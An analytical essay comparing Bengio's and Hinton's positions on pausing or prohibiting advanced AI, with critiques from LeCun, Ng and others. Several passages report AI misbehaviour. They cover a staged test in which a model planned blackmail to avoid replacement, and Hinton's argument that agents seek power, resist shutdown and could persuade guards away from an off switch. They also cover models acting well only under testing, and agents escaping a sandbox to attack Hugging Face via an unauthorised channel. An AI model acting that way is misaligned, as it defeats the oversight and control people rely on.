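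Hinton firmly believed that AI development would not be stopped. He repeated this prediction in nearly every interview, and gave it as his reason when PBS asked him directly why he had not signed. In that answer he mentioned AI's benefits mainly to support the prediction. He said AI would be tremendously useful in many fields, so people were going to develop it, and "There is no way that's going to be stopped". He was much less settled on whether a halt would be a good thing. His views ranged from "I don't think we should stop", which he told the BBC, to calling a halt sensible a day or two later.

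### Comparable resources

Hinton instead wanted more money and talent to go into safety. On PBS he estimated that 99 percent of the money went into developing AI and 1 percent into people who said that it might be dangerous, and he thought the split should be "more like 50-50". In June he told the Collision conference in Toronto that there were 99 very smart people trying to make AI better for every one trying to stop it from taking over, as quoted in Web Summit's *Godfather of AI*. He used the same ratio for both money and people, so it is best read as a figure of speech.

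The proposal to split spending evenly between development and safety is more radical than it sounds. Suppose an AI company spends 99 units on development and 1 on safety. If it keeps its total budget fixed, its development spending falls by about half, to 50, and the company slows down. If it keeps development at 99 and raises safety spending to match, its total costs almost double, and it has to find a great deal of extra money while its competitors are free to spend theirs on chips.

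If, as Hinton assumes, no firm will stop for six months because its rivals would overtake it, it is not clear why a firm would accept his alternative and give up half of its development budget indefinitely. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a company could relabel much of its ordinary work as safety research. Making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, for example, is arguably both. Hinton said in 2024 that governments should insist on the safety spending. In the interview that Digital Watch transcribed, he compared AI companies to oil companies, which governments can oblige to spend significant sums on cleaning up their waste. That is reasonable, but a government able to dictate half of a company's development budget could presumably also order it to pause.

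The proposal has an advantage over a pause because it would help even if only partly adopted. If one company raises its safety spending from 1 percent to 10, or if American companies do so and Chinese ones do not, researchers still learn more about controlling AI and can share the results with everybody, including rivals, who have little reason to refuse them. A halt that only some competitors observe may achieve very little, and on Hinton's view of China it could make things worse. Sharing safety research also does not require anyone to trust a rival's promise to hold back, which may be how he reconciled his pessimism about a pause with his hope that countries would cooperate against a takeover by machines.

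Early in 2024, Hinton put safety research at the centre of his explanation for not signing. At a Vector Institute event in Toronto, he agreed that AI was moving too fast but said "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He said that slowing down was not feasible and was "not the main point", which was to figure out how to make AI benevolent. As new evidence, he cited an attempt to slow things down at OpenAI, where he said profits had won even though the situation was "slanted entirely in favor of safety". He was apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days.

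Hinton's later objection was that slowing down was not the main point, which is different from saying that it would not happen. This objection is weaker than it looks. Solving the control problem takes time, and slower development would give researchers more of it. A pause and a larger safety budget are therefore complements, and the letter called for both. Hinton's later account may also make his thinking in March 2023 seem neater than it was. In his remark to CNN, which came within five weeks of the letter's publication and is probably the better guide, he spoke only about whether anyone could stop.

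### Asking for what will not happen

Bengio was hardly more hopeful about the companies than Hinton, but he signed to start a public discussion. Hinton granted on PBS that the letter was "maybe a sensible way of getting media attention", but said "it wasn't a sensible thing to ask for". They disagreed more about whether a person should sign a request to make a different point than about what the companies would do.

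Hinton's literalism has some merit. Readers assume that people who sign a letter want what it proposes and think it worth requesting. If scientists sign requests that they expect to fail, readers cannot tell which of their demands are serious, which is a problem for scientists who hope that governments will one day act on their warnings. Rothman complained on the New Yorker Radio Hour about people who say that nobody can stop AI and then sign a letter proposing to stop it for six months. He found Hinton's position alarming but "at least consistent".

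Still, expecting a request to be refused is usually a poor reason not to make it. Any of the labs could have paused. Hinton claimed that they would choose not to, but people often ask for things they don't expect to get. How realistic a demand is also depends a little on who supports it, so if every eminent scientist waits for it to become realistic, it will stay unrealistic. Hinton's signature would not have persuaded the Chinese government, but it might have made the request harder for Google to ignore.

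Hinton's reason for not signing is much stronger if asking for a pause could do harm. If only the most conscientious companies had stopped, or the United States had stopped and China had not, the result would have been worse by Hinton's standards than no pause, because the lead would have gone to whoever cared least. His remark about China's "big lead" came close to this argument, but he did not develop it. To guard against a partial pause, the letter called for a verifiable one by all key actors, which Hinton thought nobody could arrange.

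Hinton also had less need of the letter than most people did. Bengio wanted to raise the alarm, and a joint appeal was a natural way for a university professor to do it. Hinton could do it by resigning from Google. Royle reports that when he did, Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House all sought his advice. He reached a large audience without endorsing a proposal that he would then have had to defend. But he had little to tell that audience about what to do. "I don't have a solution at present," he told CNN, and he often envied climate campaigners, who could at least tell people to stop burning carbon.

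Bengio told the AP on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. He called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself "more on the optimistic side". Hinton did not accept the label, and told PBS that with so much uncertainty it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. When an interviewer suggested in 2024 that Hinton considered AI more dangerous than Bengio did, Hinton disagreed and said the two had "very similar views about the dangers".

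## How both came to endorse a prohibition on superintelligence

In late May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which Bengio and Hinton both signed. In a single sentence, the signatories state that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name is first on the list and Bengio's second.

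The next three names are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the laboratories that the pause letter would have stopped. They could sign because the sentence commits nobody to anything in particular. An executive who believes that his own company is the most careful one can agree with it and keep building AI. The sentence doesn't mention regulation, slowing down or stopping, although Fortune (2023) described the signatories as "calling for urgent regulation of AI".

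The center wanted to open discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute gave nearly the same purpose for its 2025 statement. But in addition to expressing a fear of extinction, as signers had in 2023, people who signed in 2025 said that nobody should build superintelligence until certain conditions were met.

Hinton had thought the pause letter unrealistic, but that objection did not apply to this sentence, which only asked for the risk to be treated as a priority. Its signatories included professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which slightly supported his hope that rival countries would cooperate against a machine takeover, although professors do not make Chinese policy.

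### A halt held in reserve

Bengio and Hinton went further in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper they wrote with other researchers. It circulated as a preprint in autumn 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Much of it is about research funding and regulation. They and their co-authors wanted AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, less than the even split Hinton had been asking for. They also wrote that governments must be prepared to halt the development and deployment of exceptionally capable future systems in response to worrying capabilities, until adequate protections were ready.

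The paper, published in a leading journal, said that governments should be ready to halt development, among other measures, if a worrying capability appeared. Development would continue by default and stop only after somebody noticed the capability. The 2025 statement reversed that default. The paper was milder than what Bengio had suggested in May 2023, when he called a ban on autonomous systems beyond GPT-4 a good start. Signing it was a bigger change of position for Hinton, who had told Reuters about a year earlier that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

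A paper with many authors is a compromise, so a given sentence in it does not necessarily reflect what any one of them would have written alone. A person can also believe, without contradiction, that a halt is impossible now and that governments should acquire the means to order one later.

In his Nobel Prize speech in December 2024, Hinton attacked technology companies for chasing "short-term profits" and called for "urgent and forceful attention" to AI safety, as BetaKit recalled when he signed the 2025 statement. He did not campaign for a halt after the speech, and when the subject came up in the summer of 2025, he dismissed the idea as flatly as he had in 2023.

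### Hinton in the summer of 2025

On 16 June 2025 Hinton appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton himself raised the idea of stopping AI development, which he said people often put to him, and gave two reasons why it would not happen. The first was that AI is "too good for too many things", including healthcare and education. The second was that it is good for battle robots, which no country that sells weapons will want to give up. He pointed out that the European rules on AI exempt military uses, and concluded that governments are willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves.

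He told Bartlett that at this point in history people really needed "a kind of world government that works", run by intelligent and thoughtful people, and that they did not have one. He put the chance that AI would wipe people out at 10 to 20 percent, which he called a gut feeling. He had some hope that enough smart people researching the problem with enough resources might find a way to build systems that would never want to harm anyone.

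Three weeks later, on 9 July, he spoke by video to the AI for Good summit in Geneva. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a report with a transcript of the session, he says that regulations are arriving but "much too slow", and that "very little is being done to address the existential threat". He also explained why he expects capable systems to resist control, and the explanation doesn't require anybody to build malice into them:

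1. A useful AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport.
2. Having more power helps with almost any goal, so an agent that wants to get things done will come to treat power as a subgoal.
3. An agent that somebody has switched off cannot finish its task, so it will also want to keep running.

His evidence was a test in which a language model learned from an engineer's emails that he was having an affair. When the testers told the model that the engineer was about to replace it, it planned to blackmail him. Because the testers had staged the situation, the test shows what a model can plan under pressure but is little evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use. The argument about subgoals does not depend on this example, but it does assume that future systems will pursue goals persistently enough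 for power and survival to be useful to them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disputes that people would build them that way.

Hinton's bluntest remarks came on 24 July, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). Sir Richard Dearlove, a host of the podcast and former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested a global disarmament treaty for AI, along the lines of Cold War arms talks. "I don't think we can do that," Hinton replied. He said nuclear weapons are "only good for blowing things up", whereas AI is mostly very good. He added that AI is much harder to monitor, because inspectors would need access to all of a country's servers, and no country will let them see everything. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he said.

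He immediately added that the "only hope" was to work out how to develop a benevolent superintelligent AI, meaning one that does not want to get rid of people. The people with the most resources would build very powerful benevolent systems, which would keep control of the malicious ones built by bad actors. He did not think an off switch would be much protection, because a system far more persuasive than any human could talk the person guarding the switch out of using it, and might also interfere with the mechanism.

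Engineers cannot write benevolence into a neural network, because they don't write its rules. Hinton compared their control over it to parents' control over a child, where punishments and rewards help but a good example matters most. He complained that companies train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers". In August, Fortune (2025) reported on his proposal to give AI a maternal instinct. The idea is attractive because a mother is far more capable than her baby but looks after it anyway. But the analogy doesn't tell an engineer what to do, and Hinton had said repeatedly in July that nobody knew how to make an AI benevolent.

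Three months before he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, Hinton's public position was that people would build it and had better learn to make it kind. Asked about regulation on the podcast, he said that politicians "will just blow with the wind" and that the big technology companies were pushing them one way. He said the public had to push them the other way, as it had on climate change so that they could stand up to the oil companies. He did not connect this to stopping anything, but it fairly describes what the organisers of the 2025 statement were trying to do.

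### Bengio's reasons for signing

In a comment attached to his signature, which Hardin quotes in full, Bengio says that frontier AI systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He says this could help to solve major global problems but carries significant risks. In his view, people must work out scientifically how to design systems that are incapable of harming anyone, and must give the public "a much stronger say".

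These correspond closely to the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, and Bengio presented them as work to be done. The sentence about design begins "To safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently thinks it might be right to build superintelligence one day. Other signatories did not share that view. The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari said it was "completely unnecessary". They would presumably be content if nobody ever met the conditions, whereas Bengio runs LawZero, a research organisation that is trying to help meet the first one.

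Bengio's standard for safety is also demanding, and it appears to conflict with Hinton's. Bengio asked for systems "fundamentally incapable" of doing harm. Hinton had said in July that any AI smarter than people would be able to wipe them out. "It'll have the ability, it mustn't want to," he told One Decision. If Hinton is right and Bengio meant his words literally, scientists could never honestly agree that Bengio's condition had been met.

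Bengio probably did not mean them so literally. In a CBS News interview published in November 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, he explained LawZero's approach by comparing today's AI systems to drivers who get a reward for reaching their destination faster. When the authorities put speed detectors along the highway, the drivers learn where they are and slow down only there, and a really clever driver may hack the detectors. Bengio said that AI systems already do something similar, behaving well when they know that someone is testing them. He wants to train AI to be like a driver who believes that God is watching and that it is impossible to hide anything.

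A driver like that could still press the accelerator. Bengio is describing a disposition that holds whether or not anyone is looking, which is much closer to Hinton's benevolence than the word "incapable" suggests. The analogy also shows a weakness in the plan the two men had endorsed in Science. A government can halt development in response to worrying capabilities only after it discovers them, which may be too late if systems behave well under test. A ban that stays in place until somebody has shown that a system is safe doesn't rely on catching it misbehaving, but the scientists judging whether it was safe would also need tests and would face the same difficulty.

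Bengio already wanted the public to have a stronger say in 2023, when he signed the pause letter mainly to start a discussion that included society as a whole. The institute released an opinion poll of 2,000 American adults with the 2025 statement. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 64% thought work on superhuman AI should stop until it was proven safe, or should be banned outright. The reasons Bengio gave in his comment explain why he would want the two conditions in place, but he didn't mention the poll, use the word "prohibition", or say who should impose one or how.

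### Hinton's reasons for signing

Hinton's reasons for signing are harder to establish. Hardin names him among the first signatories, but the press release includes no comment from him. BetaKit instead cited his Nobel speech from ten months earlier.

Hinton's remarks closest in time to his signature come from an interview in November 2025. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, circulated a clip in which he said that people should stop developing superintelligence if they could not do it safely, and that stopping might become possible if the public knew enough about the danger. The clip deserves less weight than the long transcripts from the summer, because a campaign group picks extracts that help its cause. But his point about the public fits what he had told One Decision in July, and he has said similar things since.

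Hinton was more explicit in The Times in September 2026. According to Dnes.bg's *Кръстникът на ИИ отново предупреждава*, a Bulgarian report of his remarks, he said that it would be very foolish to develop superintelligence now, when there is no scientific consensus that anyone can do so safely and controllably. He said that losing control of an AI smarter than people could be catastrophic and could even lead to human extinction. Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report, has the same remarks and adds that he thinks governments should ban such systems. He does not explicitly call for a ban in the passages it quotes. But he had signed a call for a prohibition eleven months earlier, and The Times published his remarks alongside a British bill for one, so Kommersant's inference is reasonable.

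Hinton's comment to The Times matches the first condition of the 2025 statement almost word for word. He may have found that the statement expressed his view well, or he may have been giving a quote to campaigners who already had the wording. He argued that nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence and that losing control could kill everybody, so nobody should build one until somebody knows how to control it. He had said much the same about larger models when he left Google.

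Hinton and Bengio see the role of public buy-in differently. Bengio wrote that the public should have a say because the decisions will shape everyone's future, which is a claim about who is entitled to decide. Hinton has talked about the public mainly as a counterweight to the companies. That reason for wanting people informed and angry would be somewhat weaker if politicians were willing to act without public pressure.

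### Can Hinton's remarks be reconciled?

In July Hinton saw no chance of stopping the development of AI, in October he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and in November he thought stopping might be possible. The obvious way to reconcile these positions is to distinguish superintelligence from other AI. A country could forbid systems that outperform all humans at essentially everything and still keep chatbots, medical scanners and weather models.

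Hinton did not draw this distinction himself in the summer, but it weakens some of his reasons for pessimism. His main reason was AI's usefulness, which largely does not apply to a prohibition on superintelligence, because the benefits he listed, such as better healthcare and more efficient industry, do not obviously require a machine that surpasses everybody at everything. His point about weapons is weaker but still applies. A drone that picks its own targets need not be superintelligent, though military commanders would probably want a superintelligent planner. Monitoring is as difficult as before, or worse, because a secret superintelligence project would be as hard to find as any other AI project and the reward for cheating would be greater.

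The distinction therefore answers much of the July argument, but not all of it. Hinton went on to say that the "only hope" is to make superintelligence benevolent, which assumes that somebody will build it. If he had believed in July that people might decide not to build it, that would have been another hope, and he would probably have mentioned it, since he was talking to a former intelligence chief who had just proposed a treaty. So his July and November forecasts conflict. Either he spoke too strongly in July, or he had become somewhat less pessimistic by November.

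There is much less of a conflict about what people ought to do, because someone can sign a call for a prohibition without predicting that it will happen. Hinton had held both views since May 2023, when he said that stopping might be rational but would not happen.

In 2023, however, Hinton had also treated the prediction as a reason not to sign the pause letter. He had never applied that reasoning very strictly, and had evidently been willing for years to ask governments for things he didn't expect to get. In October 2023, according to Fortune, he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots in an interview on the American programme 60 Minutes. He told the podcast One Decision that such weapons were coming and "there's no way we're gonna stop it". He also recalled on the podcast that about ten years earlier he and others had written to Britain's defence minister asking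 for regulation of autonomous weapons. The reply was that the weapons were far off and might be useful. His comments on the pause letter therefore seem more like a judgement on that letter than a rule about signing things that he gave up in 2025.

Hinton's plan for benevolent AI is also partly compatible with a conditional prohibition. The 2025 statement allows research on how to make a superintelligence that would not want to harm anyone, and its first condition more or less requires that research to succeed. But Hinton had wanted the builders to learn control by experimenting as they went. Under a ban, they could experiment only on weaker systems, and the lessons might not carry over to a superintelligence.

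His idea that powerful benevolent systems should police the malicious ones works only if careful people reach superintelligence no later than careless ones. A prohibition that bound only careful people would remove the defence he was counting on. He therefore seems to need a ban that all the most powerful countries obey, but in July he thought they would refuse the inspections that might make such a ban possible.

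### What Hinton has asked for since

Hinton did not become a campaigner for prohibition after October 2025. In December he told Zhao (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated, and that humanity might not have enough time to understand how to coexist safely with superintelligence. On 21 April 2026 he asked for strict regulation in a video address to a conference in Geneva. In Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), an AFP report, he objects that opponents who portray unregulated AI as the accelerator and regulation as the brake "want a very fast car with no steering wheel."

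The image of a steering wheel, which does not slow a car, was chosen to reassure people who oppose slowing AI down. He went on to say that nobody knows whether people can coexist with superintelligent AI, "but we are constructing it", and that they should take care to build it so that they could live in harmony with it. He still thought that perhaps one percent of the work on AI went into making it safer. His position had barely changed since the previous summer, although he had signed a call for a ban in between. This suggests that he thinks building superintelligence now should be prohibited, but keeps working on the assumption that people will build it anyway.

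Hinton's language became stronger in the autumn, after AI agents had caused real damage over the summer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI models and software. Some 700 of them coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board, Dnes.bg reports. Hinton told The Guardian that these incidents resembled the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, according to Mediafax's Romanian report of the interview, *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. He expected an event more like Chernobyl by the end of the following year, such as an AI attack on the electricity supply that caused a massive blackout, or something that paralysed the financial system for a week. He thought such an event might be enough to make people pay attention.

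He had applied the same reasoning to weapons on One Decision. Countries gave up chemical weapons after seeing them used in the First World War, and he hoped they might do the same with autonomous weapons. In both cases, people stop after a disaster that frightens them but that they can survive. Hinton said he thought society could recover from the blackout. This reasoning has an obvious flaw as a route to banning superintelligence, because by his own account a failure might leave nobody to learn from it. The warning would therefore have to come in time, from a weaker system.

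Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports two further requests from that autumn. In The Guardian interview, Hinton proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that it did more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as a warning, and accused technology companies of wanting the same arrangement, in which they release products first and people sue afterwards.

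The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the 2025 statement does, and is broader than the ban in that it would cover ordinary models as well as superintelligence. But it would apply at release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a licence to sell a model would not have prevented the attack. The Food and Drug Administration also controls experiments on people before a drug reaches the market, so a faithful copy might require permission for risky tests as well, though Hinton didn't mention this.

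His other remark, on CNN, went further. He said it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people had worked out how to live alongside them. He had just been talking about things smarter than people, so he probably meant superintelligence. If he meant AI models in general, he was asking for an indefinite halt, much wider than the one the signatories of the pause letter had wanted.

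### Bengio's call to stop training

Bengio has moved beyond the 2025 statement. In the CBS News interview of November 2026, he said that the urgent task was "to stop this crazy advance toward more and more capable systems" that nobody was sure how to control. He meant the next systems that companies will train, which need not be superintelligent. He said that after the Hugging Face incident, and after seeing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, he expected things to go wrong earlier than he had before. LawZero had changed its research programme to aim for results sooner.

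He also said the stop was most needed in the training of future systems. Most computing power, he argued, was going into that training, when people could be using it to get more benefit from the systems they already had. Keeping the new models inside the companies would not be enough, because "the models can be leaked" and "the methods can be copied". That is a reason to act at the training stage, before there is anything to steal, rather than rely on a release licence of the kind Hinton had proposed.

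Bengio's position in 2026 was close to that of the 2023 pause letter. He again wanted companies to stop training anything more powerful than the best model of the day, but without the six-month limit. He was also less specific than the letter, proposing no threshold of computing power and no date for resuming. He said that the right way to slow down, and the regulation it would take, made "an interesting discussion", but one that would not happen until people understood the danger they were in.

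The interviewer also asked Bengio about employees who had become rich when Anthropic went public and who acknowledge that they may be building something like a doomsday device. He replied that if they cared about humanity and democracy, "they should reconsider what they're doing now". He included those who work on safety at the companies, because he thinks they also contribute to the race in some ways. Hinton thinks one person's refusal can achieve little. He told Zhao that if he had never worked on AI, the field would have arrived only a week or two later. A large number of engineers leaving together could achieve more, but each would have to trust the others to go, and the companies face the same difficulty.

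When CBS News asked whether he felt positive about the future, Bengio said that he was an optimist by nature and that people can change course quickly when they see danger. He cited the pandemic, when governments acted and coordinated without waiting ten years for an international agreement. That example suggests governments could move quickly on AI, but they would depend more on each other. Closing schools in 2020 slowed the virus within a country whatever its neighbours did, while stopping AI training protects a country much less if its rivals continue.

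## The case against both appeals

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, was chief AI scientist at Meta when the 2023 letter came out. He was wrongly listed as a signatory. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he wrote on Twitter, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*. He later deleted the post. He gave his reasons on 7 April 2023 in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, which billed the event as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

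### A distant danger

In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain in the next few decades. He objected that nobody yet had a design with a chance of getting there, so work on making such machines safe was premature. He compared such work to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car.

He was sure that language models were not that design. People mistake fluency for intelligence, he said, but these systems know the world almost entirely through text. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a language model trains on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He concluded that people learn in a way engineers had not reproduced, and that bigger models with more data would not close the gap.

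LeCun expected the eventual design to be much easier to control, because engineers would give it explicit objectives. He thought people clever enough to build a superintelligence would very likely be clever enough to choose good objectives for it. He also did not expect it to seek power. He argued that humans want to dominate one another because they are a social species, and that engineers have no reason to build that motive into a machine.

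Hinton's argument about subgoals, which he made in Geneva in 2025, is a direct reply to the last point. An agent does not need an instinct for domination if power is useful for whatever it is trying to do. Bengio answered the point about objectives in a 2024 post on his website, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He describes a company that gives an AI a goal G and a safety specification S, which only approximates what people find unacceptable. If the AI can easily achieve G within S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for readings of S that fit the wording but not the intent, much as a company's lawyers search a tax code for loopholes.

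Bengio has the stronger argument in this exchange. Legislators are intelligent, yet people find loopholes all the time in the explicit rules they write. A new design might make an AI follow its objectives more faithfully, but somebody would still have to write those objectives down. LeCun could fairly reply that nobody knows how serious the problem will be in a system that nobody has designed.

LeCun and Bengio disagreed less about timing than their tone suggests. LeCun's "few decades" overlaps with the 5 to 20 years that Bengio gave in August 2023. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee that July, Bengio even counted LeCun among the leading researchers who had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Bengio replied to "not yet" by repeating that law is slow, and added that nobody can be sure that some trick on top of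 current methods won't be enough. If Bengio is right that governments move slowly, even LeCun's forecast is a reason to start early, though not necessarily with a ban.

The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, a report on the 2025 statement, includes LeCun's recent view that language models are overrated and heading for a technological dead end. In September 2026 he was still calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Bengio had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by 2025. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had made much more growth in capability possible.

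### What happened in 2026

In the 2023 conversation, LeCun said that machines "can't really plan at all" and could only produce plans they had stored in memory. Ng said he saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping. He assumed that an AI would need human-level intelligence to escape, which he thought was decades away, and would then have to outwit billions of people who wanted to stop it. He called that implausible for decades, maybe centuries.

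OpenAI's agents coordinated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face among themselves, which is hard to reconcile with these claims. The agents may have only recombined plans from their training data, but that would mean an AI can do serious damage without the kind of planning LeCun had in mind. They did escape, in the ordinary sense of the word, although they did not outwit billions of people.

Ng also rejected the precedent that the Future of Life Institute had cited for its pause, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed rules for research on recombinant DNA. He argued that governments can make companies shut down their servers but cannot recall a pathogen once it escapes. The difference is real as long as a dangerous model stays on servers that somebody can identify, but it disappears if the model leaks. Bengio gave the risk of a leak as one of his reasons in 2026 for stopping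 at the training stage.

The incident does not refute LeCun's forecast about human-level intelligence, since software that can break into a company may still be unable to learn to drive in 20 hours. But it undermines the inference from "not human-level" to "not yet dangerous". Bengio had already rejected that inference in his June 2023 FAQ, where he wrote that AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people in every ability. It might need human help to act in the physical world, but it could get that help by manipulating or paying people.

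This is better evidence for the concerns behind the 2023 letter than for the 2025 prohibition. The agents were presumably not superintelligent by either of the institute's definitions, so the prohibition would not have covered them. A halt at GPT-4's level would have covered them if anyone had extended it for three years. And if LeCun is right that language models will never become superintelligent, a ban on superintelligence would barely restrict the companies building them for a long time, so the remoteness of superintelligence is a rather weak reason to oppose the ban.

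### Research and its benefits

LeCun had a broader objection, which does apply to the 2025 statement. He said that delaying research and development smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He accepted that governments might regulate AI products, as they do drugs, cars and aircraft, but he thought restricting research would only deprive people of knowledge they could use to make the technology safer. He told Ng that the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press for fear of what people might read, and that the region became an intellectual backwater.

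A prohibition on developing superintelligence restricts research regardless of how the system is designed. It might eventually affect LeCun's own field more than the language models he disparages, since he described human-level intelligence as the big challenge for AI research. Neither his alternative of regulating products nor Hinton's licensing proposal would cover models still being tested.

Ng's main concern was lost benefits. He said people were already using AI in education and health care, and that a model better than GPT-4 would help all of these applications. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to his readers, Ng (2023) added that human-level AI would take decades to reach and that a six-month pause was unlikely to make much useful difference. He preferred to increase work on safety, transparency and auditing while development continued. On enforcement, he called a voluntary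 pause unworkable and a compulsory one worse.

Ng thought a six-month pause was too short to make anyone safer but long enough to do a lot of harm. The two views are consistent, because he expected the benefits from the very next models and the danger, if any, from systems decades away. Still, the harm would have been only a six-month delay to whatever GPT-4's successors could do better.

Bengio accepted that delay has a cost. In his 2024 post he suggested that it might be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" if people used the time to learn how to control the risks. His reasoning amounts to a comparison of expected losses. If a delay costs C in lost benefits and lowers the probability of a disaster of size L by Δp, it is worth having when

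Δp × L > C.

Bengio argued that L is enormous and that the probability of disaster is not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. But that figure is the total risk, and the inequality depends on how much of it a delay would remove. If Ng was right that six months would achieve nothing, then Δp was zero and the size of the disaster made no difference. Bengio's argument therefore supports a delay that people use well, but much less clearly supports the six-month pause he endorsed. He also remarked that calls to speed up often come from rich people and lobbyists with a financial stake, which may be true but does not address Ng's objection.

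The 2025 wording meets part of this objection. It leaves companies free to improve medical or educational tools, and its conditions for lifting the ban are meant to ensure that the delay achieves something. But people who think the largest benefits would come from superintelligence itself would be giving up more than Ng was asked to in 2023, and for an unknown length of time.

### Harm already happening

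Other researchers thought the letter warned of the wrong dangers. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected within days, in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

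They said the letter neglected three harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make their products, synthetic media was reproducing oppression and making information less reliable, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed longtermism for directing attention to imaginary "digital minds" instead. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them responsible for what their systems produce. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

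The Future of Life Institute replied the same day that it was also concerned about present harms, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. Bengio's published reasons for signing were closer to the critics' concerns than his signature suggested. LeCun told Ng's audience at the time that Bengio was worried about companies controlling AI for profit and developing it in secret, which fairly summarizes much of Bengio's post.

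By 2024 people had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it would take up all the public's attention. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet so that child labour gets attention, and that both camps should unite because they want government to protect the public. His answer is reasonable, but neither side offered any measurement of whether one concern crowds out the other. It also doesn't address the critics' most interesting point, that talk of powerful digital minds makes the software seem responsible for what companies do: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

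The 2025 statement addresses less of what these critics wanted than the letter did. The letter called for watermarks and for liability when AI causes harm, while the statement calls only for a ban on something that does not exist yet. The statement's condition of strong public buy-in partly meets another of their demands, that decisions about AI should not be left to technology executives or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley. But they wanted the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants, to have a say, which is not the same as a majority in an opinion poll.

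### What exactly should stop, and why

Sam Altman, whose company was the letter's most obvious target, agreed with parts of it but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He was speaking by video to an event at MIT on 13 April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also told the audience that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4.

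If so, the letter asked OpenAI to hold off on something it was not yet doing. It also did not ask companies to stop making existing models more capable without a giant new training run, for example by connecting them to other software. Altman's complaint was therefore fair, but he does not seem to have said where he would have put the pause. Six weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that this 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter, though it dropped the call for a pause.

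The 2025 statement also lacks technical detail. It names an outcome to avoid but not the work that leads to it, so anyone who wanted to comply would know less about what to stop than in 2023.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety, wanted to know the reason for stopping. He wrote that extreme caution was "far from absurd" and that a single major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to win him over. But Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, first put four questions to the signatories:

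1. Would their reasoning also have justified a pause on the printing press, radio or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anybody know when it was safe to resume?
4. How could people who had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive now call it dangerous?

A friend who had signed gave Aaronson one answer to the second question. The friend said researchers had been writing papers about ChatGPT's safety problems when GPT-4 made their work obsolete, and they did not want that to happen again. Aaronson said six months might not save civilisation but was about right for getting papers into conferences.

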